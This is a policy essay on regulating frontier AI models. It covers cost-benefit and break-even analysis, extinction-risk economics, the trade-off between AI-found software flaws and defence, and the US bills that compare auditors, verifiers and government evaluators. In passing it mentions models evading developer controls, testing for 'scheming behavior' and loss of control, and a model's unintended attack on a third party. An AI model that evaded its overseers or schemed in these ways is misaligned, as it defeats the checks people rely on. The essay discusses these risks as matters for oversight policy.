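Since 1981, American presidents have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. An analyst starts with a baseline, which is what would happen without the decision. If a new model would provide $10 billion in benefits, but a rival's public model already provides $9 billion of them, releasing the new model adds only $1 billion. The analyst measures harms against the same baseline, counting only what the new model would add to the harm criminals can already do with existing tools.

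Agencies compare deaths with money by using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the US Department of Transportation used for 2024. At that value, a disaster that killed 50,000 people and destroyed $315 billion of property would cost $1 trillion.

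Analysts also discount future costs and benefits, because people generally prefer to have money sooner and can invest it in the meantime. Long-standing White House guidance uses rates of 3% and 7% a year. A $1 trillion loss in 30 years is worth about $412 billion today at 3% and $131 billion at 7%. Discounting makes little difference to a cyberattack next year, but it can greatly reduce the value of benefits that arrive slowly, such as new medicines. It also reduces the weight of harm to later generations, and many philosophers and some economists object to discounting people's welfare just because they live later.

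A positive total can hide large losses for particular people. If a model saves software companies $10 billion and costs hospitals $4 billion, the country gains a net $6 billion, but the hospitals are worse off unless somebody compensates them. The patient who takes the risk of a medicine usually gets the benefit, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model.

### The break-even probability

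Analysts often know more about benefits than about the chance of a disaster. They can then calculate the break-even probability, the probability of harm at which expected costs equal expected benefits:

break-even probability = yearly benefits ÷ loss from a catastrophe

As a hypothetical example, if releasing a model brings $10 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe cancels the whole gain.

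| Yearly benefits | $100 billion catastrophe | $1 trillion catastrophe | $10 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Reviewers who disagree about the exact risk can still agree on a decision. If one estimates it at 0.01% a year and another at 0.2%, both would allow the release because both estimates are below 1%. If their estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, the calculation isn't enough to decide, and they should look for evidence of whether the risk is above or below 1%.

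The table also shows a weakness of the FRONTIER Act's test. A company with a $100 billion model could accept ten times the risk of a company with a $10 billion model. If a verifier found a new danger, a company could raise its estimate of the benefits instead of improving its safeguards.

The same method works for delays. Delaying the $10 billion model by three months costs $2.5 billion, which is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. Some of that reduction comes from the delay itself, because customers cannot misuse the model before its release. If the yearly risk is 0.4%, a three-month delay avoids 0.1 percentage points of risk. The developer would have to remove at least another 0.15 points by improving the model's safeguards during the delay.

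The result of this calculation depends a good deal on who does it. Suppose the developer earns $3 billion of the yearly benefits and the company is worth $100 billion, which is the most it can lose in a catastrophe. Its break-even probability is then 3 ÷ 100, or 3%, three times society's. An honest company that considered only its shareholders would release a model with a 2% yearly risk, even though the expected harm to society would be twice the benefit.

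### Extreme losses

Break-even calculations need a figure for the loss, and for the worst disasters that figure can depend almost entirely on cases for which there is hardly any data. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a loss above $1 billion. If each tenfold increase in the size of a loss makes it 20 times less likely, the expected loss is about $0.4 billion a year, counting losses up to $100 trillion. About half of that comes from losses below $10 billion. If each tenfold increase makes a loss only five times less likely, the expected loss is about $7 billion a year, and more than half comes from losses above $10 trillion. Raising the upper limit to $1,000 trillion would roughly double this second expected loss.

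Statisticians call this second pattern a fat tail. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed that a fat tail can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis, a result he called the dismal theorem. He assumed that people do not know how fat the tail is, and that each dollar matters more to them as they become poorer. Under these assumptions, the expected loss of welfare can be infinite, so society should be willing to give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

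William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including the assumption that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The theorem would also justify spending nearly everything on any remote danger that might end civilization, such as an asteroid, and society can't do that for several dangers at once. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the infinite result disappears once an analyst limits the size of the possible loss.

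A limit helps less with AI than one might hope. Valuing about 8.3 billion lives at $13.7 million each puts the cost of human extinction at roughly $114 quadrillion, so the $10 billion model would break even at a yearly extinction risk of about one in 11 million. No existing test could show that a model's risk was below that. The calculation is also doubtful because it applies a value derived from tiny individual risks to the death of everyone, and an American value to the whole world.

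The critics are right that Weitzman's theorem does not justify unlimited sacrifices to avoid catastrophe. But his work shows that an analyst should not quietly leave out extreme cases because they are hard to estimate. A reviewer could require the company to calculate the result with and without them. If including them changes the decision, the decision depends on a judgement about extinction, which lawmakers should make openly.

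### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a project can have positive expected benefits and still be a mistake if it is irreversible and people could learn more by waiting. They were writing about developing wild land, but the same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose a model is equally likely to prove safe or dangerous. Publishing the weights would bring a net benefit of $30 billion if it is safe and a net loss of $20 billion if it is dangerous:

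publish now: (0.5 × 30) − (0.5 × 20) = $5 billion

Waiting a year would lose $3 billion of the benefit if the model is safe. But if the year's research showed for certain which kind of model it was, the developer could publish it only if it was safe:

wait, then decide: 0.5 × 27 = $13.5 billion

Publishing now passes a simple cost-benefit test, yet waiting is worth $8.5 billion more. Economists call this extra value option value.

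A delay is worthwhile only if someone uses it to learn whether the model is dangerous. If the developer published the model after a year regardless of what the research found, the expected gain would fall to $3.5 billion. In this example, the research would need at least a 15% chance of exposing a dangerous model to justify the wait, assuming it never led the developer to reject a safe one. A law that imposes a delay should therefore also require the tests and give someone access to the results.

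A developer that offers the model only as a service can still withdraw it, so it gives up less by releasing early. It can also learn from real use, which laboratory tests may not reproduce. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society does best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and the companies using it do not bear all of them. A regulator could apply this by allowing access to a small group of customers first, then to more as evidence accumulates. But this would not undo a catastrophe among the first customers, and waiting can also do irreversible harm, such as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

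### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to AI as a whole in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the paper's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained, so it has to choose how long to continue.

The best time to stop is when another 10% of consumption is no longer worth a 1% risk to everyone's life. That happens when people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts from a ratio of about six, based on estimates of the value of a statistical life. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so the ratio rises.

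The ratio rises faster if people who are already rich gain less from extra consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the ratio reaches ten only after consumption has grown about 55-fold. If each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before, the ratio reaches ten after consumption has grown by 57%.

| Welfare from each doubling of consumption | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
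|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 40 years | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.5 years | 1.6 times the starting level | 4% |

If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become very rich. Most economists think welfare rises more slowly than that, which would make the acceptable risk smaller.

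The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives. If people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1% a year, halving the death rate raises the discounted value of a lifetime by a third, even without extra consumption. People could therefore accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25% in return. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes Jones's results as showing that explosive growth is worth the existential risk only if utility is near-logarithmic or life expectancy rises substantially.

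These are strong assumptions for a regulator to rely on. Nobody knows the growth rate or the risk, and a government might be unable to stop AI once the economy depended on it. Counting people not yet born would make extinction worse and shorten the time AI was worth using. The model does help explain why thoughtful people disagree so much. Of two economists with the same estimate of the risk, one could recommend stopping after four years and the other after forty, depending on how much they think being rich is worth.

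In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. He also noted that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* cites his estimate that spending to reduce AI risk should be at least 1% of GDP a year.

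Spending around $300 billion a year on AI safety in the United States would cost $3 trillion over ten years. If each life is valued at $10 million, this would break even by cutting the chance of all 340 million Americans dying by about 0.09 percentage points. The calculation supports spending much more than governments and companies do now, provided the money would reduce the risk. It is weak evidence for the exact figure, since researchers do not know how much another $300 billion would improve safety.

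### Other ways to decide

Some regulators avoid combining costs and benefits into a single total, particularly when the probability estimates are poor. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers only cost-effective measures. A stronger version requires developers to prove that a product is safe before selling it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger version gives no guidance when holding back also creates serious risks. For example, a rule that kept hospitals from using a model that finds security flaws could leave them vulnerable to attackers who have a similar model.

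A fixed safety goal sets a maximum risk whatever the benefits, so companies cannot justify exceeding it by claiming greater benefits. Under the US nuclear regulator's 1986 goals, a reactor should raise a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1%, or about one extra death a year per two million people. A fixed goal still requires someone to measure the risk, and it gives companies no reason to reduce the risk further once they have met it.

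British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts have read this to mean an employer must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent. The rule deliberately favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reject any safeguard that cost more than it saved. In practice, Britain's safety regulator combines the rule with upper limits on the risk that workers and the public may face.

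The rules can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Assume the $10 billion model has a 0.5% yearly risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so its expected harm is $5 billion a year. A safeguard costing $600 million a year would lower the risk to 0.45%, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act test | The model passes without the safeguard |
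| Cost-benefit analysis of the safeguard | Do not add it, since it costs $100 million more than it saves |
| Reasonably practicable | Add it, since the cost is only 1.2 times the harm prevented |
| Fixed goal of one in 1,000 a year | The model fails with or without the safeguard |
| Strong precaution | Hold the model back until the developer shows it is safe |

The Food and Drug Administration compares a drug's benefits and risks without adding them up. Its reviewers use four headings: the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks, including how doctors could manage them. Under each heading they set out the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusions, then they explain the decision. A serious side effect may be acceptable in a drug for a cancer with no other treatment but not in a new headache pill.

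Someone reviewing an AI model could use similar headings: what people need the model for, what existing models already do, what the new one adds, and which dangers remain after safeguards. Weighing benefits against harms would be harder than for a drug, which has a few approved uses and clinical trial results. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so reviewers could reach almost any conclusion by choosing which to emphasize.

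The British combination of a fixed ceiling on risk and a duty to add every reasonable safeguard below it is probably the best starting point for frontier AI. The ceiling would stop companies from accepting a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for profit. Written comparisons of benefits and harms, like the drug regulator's, would help most in deciding who gets access and how soon.

### What is known about the benefits

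The FRONTIER Act's test, cost-benefit analysis of a release and the drug regulator's comparison all need evidence of a model's benefits, but much of the best-known evidence concerns AI in general rather than any one model. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or around $90 billion a year. He put the gain at about 0.6% when he included the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

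A developer could not fairly claim much of this as a benefit of releasing its next model. Most of Furman's figure comes from construction and equipment, and a three-month delay to one model would be unlikely to stop the construction. But GDP leaves out most of the value people get from a free chatbot. Productivity gains may also come later, since companies often have to reorganize their work before a new technology makes them more productive. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes this as a "productivity J-curve", in which large investments that statisticians do not fully measure come before the measured gains.

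Weather forecasting offers clearer evidence. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, through September 6, the model had predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the National Hurricane Center's official five-day forecasts. An extra day's warning can save lives if people use it to leave. But this model only forecasts weather, so its success is weak evidence of the benefits of releasing a general-purpose model that can also write computer viruses.

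General-purpose models are also beginning to produce scientific benefits. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets tested. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News (2026), and specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Binding is an early step towards a medicine. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, and those that do often take ten years or more. A reviewer should therefore count a possible medicine as a benefit but discount it for the risk of failure and the delay, and ask whether a few approved laboratories could do the same work before a general release.

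### Software flaws on both sides

AI's ability to find software flaws is both a benefit and a danger. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

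Even if attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of published flaws, twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited ones, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. An increase does not prove that AI caused the extra attacks. Attackers might have found some of the flaws anyway, and defenders can fix published flaws. The total also does not measure how much damage each attack did.

Large companies can fix newly discovered flaws quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Volunteers who maintain free software have far less capacity. According to a VulnCheck count reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws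 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

Finding a software flaw does little good until someone installs a fix. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

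Access and timing therefore affect the balance as much as the model's ability does. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws, and each one would cost its victims $10 million if attackers exploited it. If defenders get the model three months before attackers do and fix 800 of the flaws, attackers can exploit at most 200, and the possible damage falls from $10 billion to $2 billion. If defenders fix only 4%, the possible damage is still $9.6 billion. In that case, a regulator would do more good by paying for repairs than by extending the delay.

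### Lost innovation and competition with China

Opponents of strict rules argue that regulators notice the disasters they fail to prevent but overlook the inventions they hold back. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, said that Congress had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Drug regulation gives some support to this concern. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the lost drugs would have been useless.

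The simple estimate of $2.5 billion for a three-month delay may also be too low. If benefits start at $10 billion a year and grow by 50% annually, and the delay pushes back all later benefits, the loss over five years is about $18 billion. To offset that loss, the delay would have to cut the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1.8 percentage points. Repeated delays could cost more, though a developer might recover some of the time by preparing its next model during the review.

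This is a good reason to keep reviews short and to start them before training ends. It is a weaker argument against reviewing models at all, since a disaster could also set innovation back. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies elsewhere, and the scandal led to the 1962 law. An AI catastrophe might similarly lead to rules much harsher than the ones companies oppose today.

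One argument against delaying an American model is that it gives Chinese developers time to catch up. If one of them then released a comparable model with fewer safeguards, the world would face much the same danger and the United States would have less influence over it. The break-even calculation can include this risk. If a three-month delay cuts the risk from the American model by 0.5 percentage points but creates a 10% chance of a rival release that adds 2 points, the net reduction is 0.5 − (0.1 × 2), or 0.3 points, which is enough to justify the $2.5 billion cost. If the chance of a rival release is 20%, the net reduction is only 0.1 points, which is too little to justify the cost.

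The harm from delaying American AI companies depends partly on the size of their lead over China. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. That suggests the United States could accept some short delays without losing its lead, although capacity at one site is only a rough guide to a country's progress, and the best Chinese models are only months behind.

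Delaying a model's release also doesn't have to slow research, since the developer can keep using the model internally. The US lead over China would then shrink little, though the risks of internal use would remain. Stopping internal use or the next training run would shrink the lead more, so a regulator should need stronger evidence before doing either. Some safety rules, such as requirements to guard a model's weights, would protect the lead as well as help prevent a catastrophe. A Chinese agency that stole the weights would gain in a day what might otherwise take months of research.

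## Choosing who reviews a model and by what standard

Members of Congress disagree about who should decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Their proposals also differ on what standard a model must meet and whether a company must wait for a reviewer's answer before it uses or releases the model.

### The main proposals

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Trahan announced a revised version in November, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

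The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 and a draft text on December 2. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, argues that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before people use their systems widely (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

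The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already backed independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted them required of every company by law.

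Anthropic has written its own bill, which Politico obtained and published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms. The table compares the four proposals, using the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who reviews | When | What could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Licensed private verifiers | At least every six months | An emergency order over an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides those on the same subjects |
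| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Before release | Refusal of approval | Stronger ones stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Before internal use or release | The Commerce secretary's judgement that it is unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that register with the government | Periodically | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some |

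The July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act both cover a company's internal use of its models. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test a model before staff could use it, while a FRONTIER Act verifier could review internal use that had been going on for months.

An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give the job of testing models to the Energy Department instead. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The department would have 90 days from enactment to start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the testers would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", and some of the tests would be classified.

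The Energy Department is a reasonable choice for classified work, since its laboratories design nuclear weapons and already have cleared staff and secure supercomputers. But the bill only requires developers to take part in the tests before deploying a model, and sets no score that the model has to reach. A developer could still release a model that did alarmingly well at building weapons. The bill is better understood as a way to collect evidence for a later law.

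### What a model has to satisfy

Reviewers with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions if they apply different standards. Suppose a developer's filters block 90% of testers' attempts to get help with a biological weapon, while its closest rival's block 97%.

An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own safety framework would pass the model if the company had promised 85%. A verifier using the July FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test might accept 90% for a very useful model and reject it for a less useful one. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the standard, and if it required 95%, the model would fail however useful it was.

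A court could reach yet another answer. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, which normally means taking reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The rival's 97% would be good evidence that the developer could reasonably have done better. This standard rises as the industry improves, without anyone rewriting the law. But courts usually apply a duty of care after someone has suffered harm, and companies can't be sure beforehand what a court will consider reasonable.

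The government could also sort models into hazard levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The scale draws on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling pathogens. Officials would publish the scale within six months.

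A laboratory that works with Ebola has to take the precautions set for that level of hazard, whatever the benefits of its research. AI companies could follow similarly clear rules if models were assigned hazard levels, and a reviewer could check compliance without deciding what the model was worth. But a pathogen usually stays in the same category for years, whereas a few weeks of extra training could move a model up a level, so companies would have to repeat the classification after every major update.

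Fathom, an organization that promotes licensed verification, makes the good point that the July FRONTIER Act sets one public standard without fixing a single testing method in law, so verifiers can compete to find better methods. Verifiers could have the same freedom under a numerical standard. For example, the law could require filters to stop 95% of skilled attackers and let each verifier decide how to find and organize the attackers.

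Trahan's revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Without them, one verifier could accept 85% while another insisted on 95%, and both could say they had done their job properly. A government minimum would prevent this. Officials will sometimes set the number wrong, but they can correct one published number more easily than a dozen private judgements.

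### One company under the July FRONTIER Act

The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives has three tiers of duties, each adding to the one before it. The financial thresholds apply to a company and its affiliates over the previous three years.

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
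| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; summarize the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier |

A laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent, because the large tier also requires revenue. Until it released a model, it would have to give the government little except incident reports. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the department would need a new law to cover it.

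The definition of an incident is better than California's in that a developer would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt.

A company that has earned $12 billion and spent $20 billion on AI in three years would be in the top tier. In this example, the bill becomes law on January 1, 2027, and the Commerce Department licenses its first verifier that October, three months after its rules are due.

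| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The company starts publishing a report with each new model |
| June 30, 2027 | The Commerce Department issues its rules and opens a channel for incident reports |
| January 1, 2028 | The company publishes its framework, registers and hires an auditor |
| October 1, 2028 | The company hires a licensed verifier |
| April 1, 2029 | The verifier sends its first report to the company and the department at the same time |
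| April 15, 2029 | The company tells the verifier how it will fix any problems |
| April 22, 2029 | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate |
| May 1, 2029 | The company files its response with the department and publishes a redacted report |

The auditor and the verifier have different jobs. If the framework promises 20 hours of testing whether the model can help with biological weapons, the auditor checks that the company did the 20 hours, and the verifier asks whether that was enough.

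The verifier's first report could arrive 27 months after enactment. If models' abilities doubled every four months, they would have grown more than 100-fold by then. The timetable also depends on the department, because the duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the department first licenses a verifier that has room for a client. If the licensing office were short of staff, the duty could start months late without anyone breaking the law.

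Once the system was running, the verifier would review the company, not each model before release. A company that released a model every two months would release three between regular reports. If the verifier decided new evidence had overturned an earlier conclusion, it would have seven days to send an extra report. The company would then have 21 days after receiving the report to file a response with the department. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

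The bill sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a filing 90 days late could cost a company $90 million. Failing to register would cost only $10,000 a day, or $900,000 for the same delay, which is a small sum for a company that spends at least $1 billion on AI.

The bill is much vaguer about what happens when a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate. The company must respond to the recommendations and file the verifier's opinion of its response, but no section directly penalizes it for rejecting them. The department would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. If those rules were weak, a company could receive a damning report, publish a redacted copy and leave its safeguards unchanged, unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

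The verifier would at least have a reason to be frank. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company did not make the recommended changes.

### Federal and state law

Trahan and Obernolte had started in June with a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Its most disputed provision, reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, meaning that federal law would have overridden them.

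In most other ways the draft resembled the state laws it would have replaced. IAPP's *A view from DC* found similar duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But the draft's penalties were much larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws capped the total for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million.

After seven weeks of comments, Trahan and Obernolte turned the parts concerning the Commerce Department into the FRONTIER Act. The nine-section July bill left out the whistleblower protections and narrowed the preemption of state law to transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office said the preemption was aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate child safety, privacy and their own purchases of AI.

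The narrower version won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had objected to the June draft but now backs the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Capitol Releases, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted to fix some flaws.

Companies have a fair argument for a single national law. If states count training computation differently, a developer needs several legal opinions about one model, and engineers handling an emergency may have to file different reports in different states. But the states acted first, and they can fix mistakes faster than Congress usually does. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave people with less protection than they have now.

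If a federal law immediately overrode California's SB 53 but gave companies a year to publish federal safety frameworks, Californians would go a year without an enforceable duty to rely on. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins.

Trahan's revision changed this part of the bill most clearly. Hashim and colleagues report that neither the revised bill nor the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would override stronger state laws, and they call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

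Under a federal floor, companies follow whichever rule is stricter. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, a company has to report to the federal government within 72 hours. If New York later cut its deadline to 24 hours, the company would have to meet that too. A floor makes the rules less uniform, but it lets a state respond to a new danger while Congress is still debating it.

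### What the companies want

Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each company and its models. They would not need a licence, and the company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report it.

The government could then block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The July FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

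Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is plausible because the draft would require the federal government to prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge before restricting a model. The government did not have to do that in June, when it used its export-control powers to restrict two Anthropic models.

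Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible policies it had been advocating since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised to revise the text after the backlash. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". That addresses only one of the objections, and the high bar for blocking a model mattered at least as much to the critics.

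Anthropic's chief executive went much further the next month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

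On November 30, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested a different kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing adequate safeguards. An agreement among companies could take effect sooner than a law. But a company that broke it would face no fine, and its rivals would then have a strong reason to break it too.

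David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. A speed limit does carry that risk, since the company in the lead when it starts may stay there. The risk is smaller with embedded evaluators, who would inconvenience the leading companies most and would not affect start-ups at all if the law covered only the largest developers.

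### Auditors, verifiers or government staff

Disclosure with a yearly audit is the cheapest form of review and could begin soonest, because the leading companies already publish frameworks. The government doesn't have to know in advance what a safe model looks like. Auditors can also reach a fairly definite answer, because they check whether the company ran the tests it promised. But a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily. And if a company releases a model the day after an audit, almost a year may pass before an auditor reviews how it handled the release.

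Licensed verifiers can ask whether the framework itself is any good. They can also pay engineers what AI companies pay, which a federal agency can't. To see how many they would need, suppose five very large developers each require two reports a year, and each report takes ten people 12 weeks:

5 developers × 2 reports × 10 people × 12 weeks = 1,200 person-weeks

At 45 weeks a year, this is about 27 full-time staff across all the verifiers, which seems manageable. But each report would get only 120 person-weeks, and METR spent about 28 on a single question about Anthropic. A verifier could examine about four questions in that depth, but a framework covers many more. The July bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether there were enough verifiers. A more basic worry is that the companies would choose and pay the verifiers.

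Government evaluators have no clients to please. They can use classified information about attackers and compare several companies' methods without passing one company's secrets to another. Governments already station staff inside some businesses. Bank examiners work on site at the largest American banks, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the Pentagon places staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. According to Amodei, Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

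Placing ten evaluators in each of five companies would take 50 people and cost about $23 million a year, based on the Institute for Progress's figures of $457,000 per employee. That is slightly more than the annual budget the House bill would authorize for CAISI, but very little compared with the cost of one leading model.

Funding government reviews may be easier than getting people to trust them. The Pentagon buys AI from some of these companies, so the government has its own reasons to want powerful models quickly. An administration could also use safety reviews to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring written findings, protecting evaluators from dismissal for their conclusions, and giving companies a right of appeal.

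The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which provides a safeguard when evaluators miss a problem. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim could seek compensation from the developer, whatever the evaluators had concluded. Liability gives companies a reason to look for problems that no evaluator has asked about. It works less well for a catastrophe, which could cost more than the company is worth.

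For the handful of largest developers, government evaluators are probably worth the extra cost. The hard part is finding 50 qualified people, and Congress could use licensed verifiers until the government has hired those people.

### Approval before release

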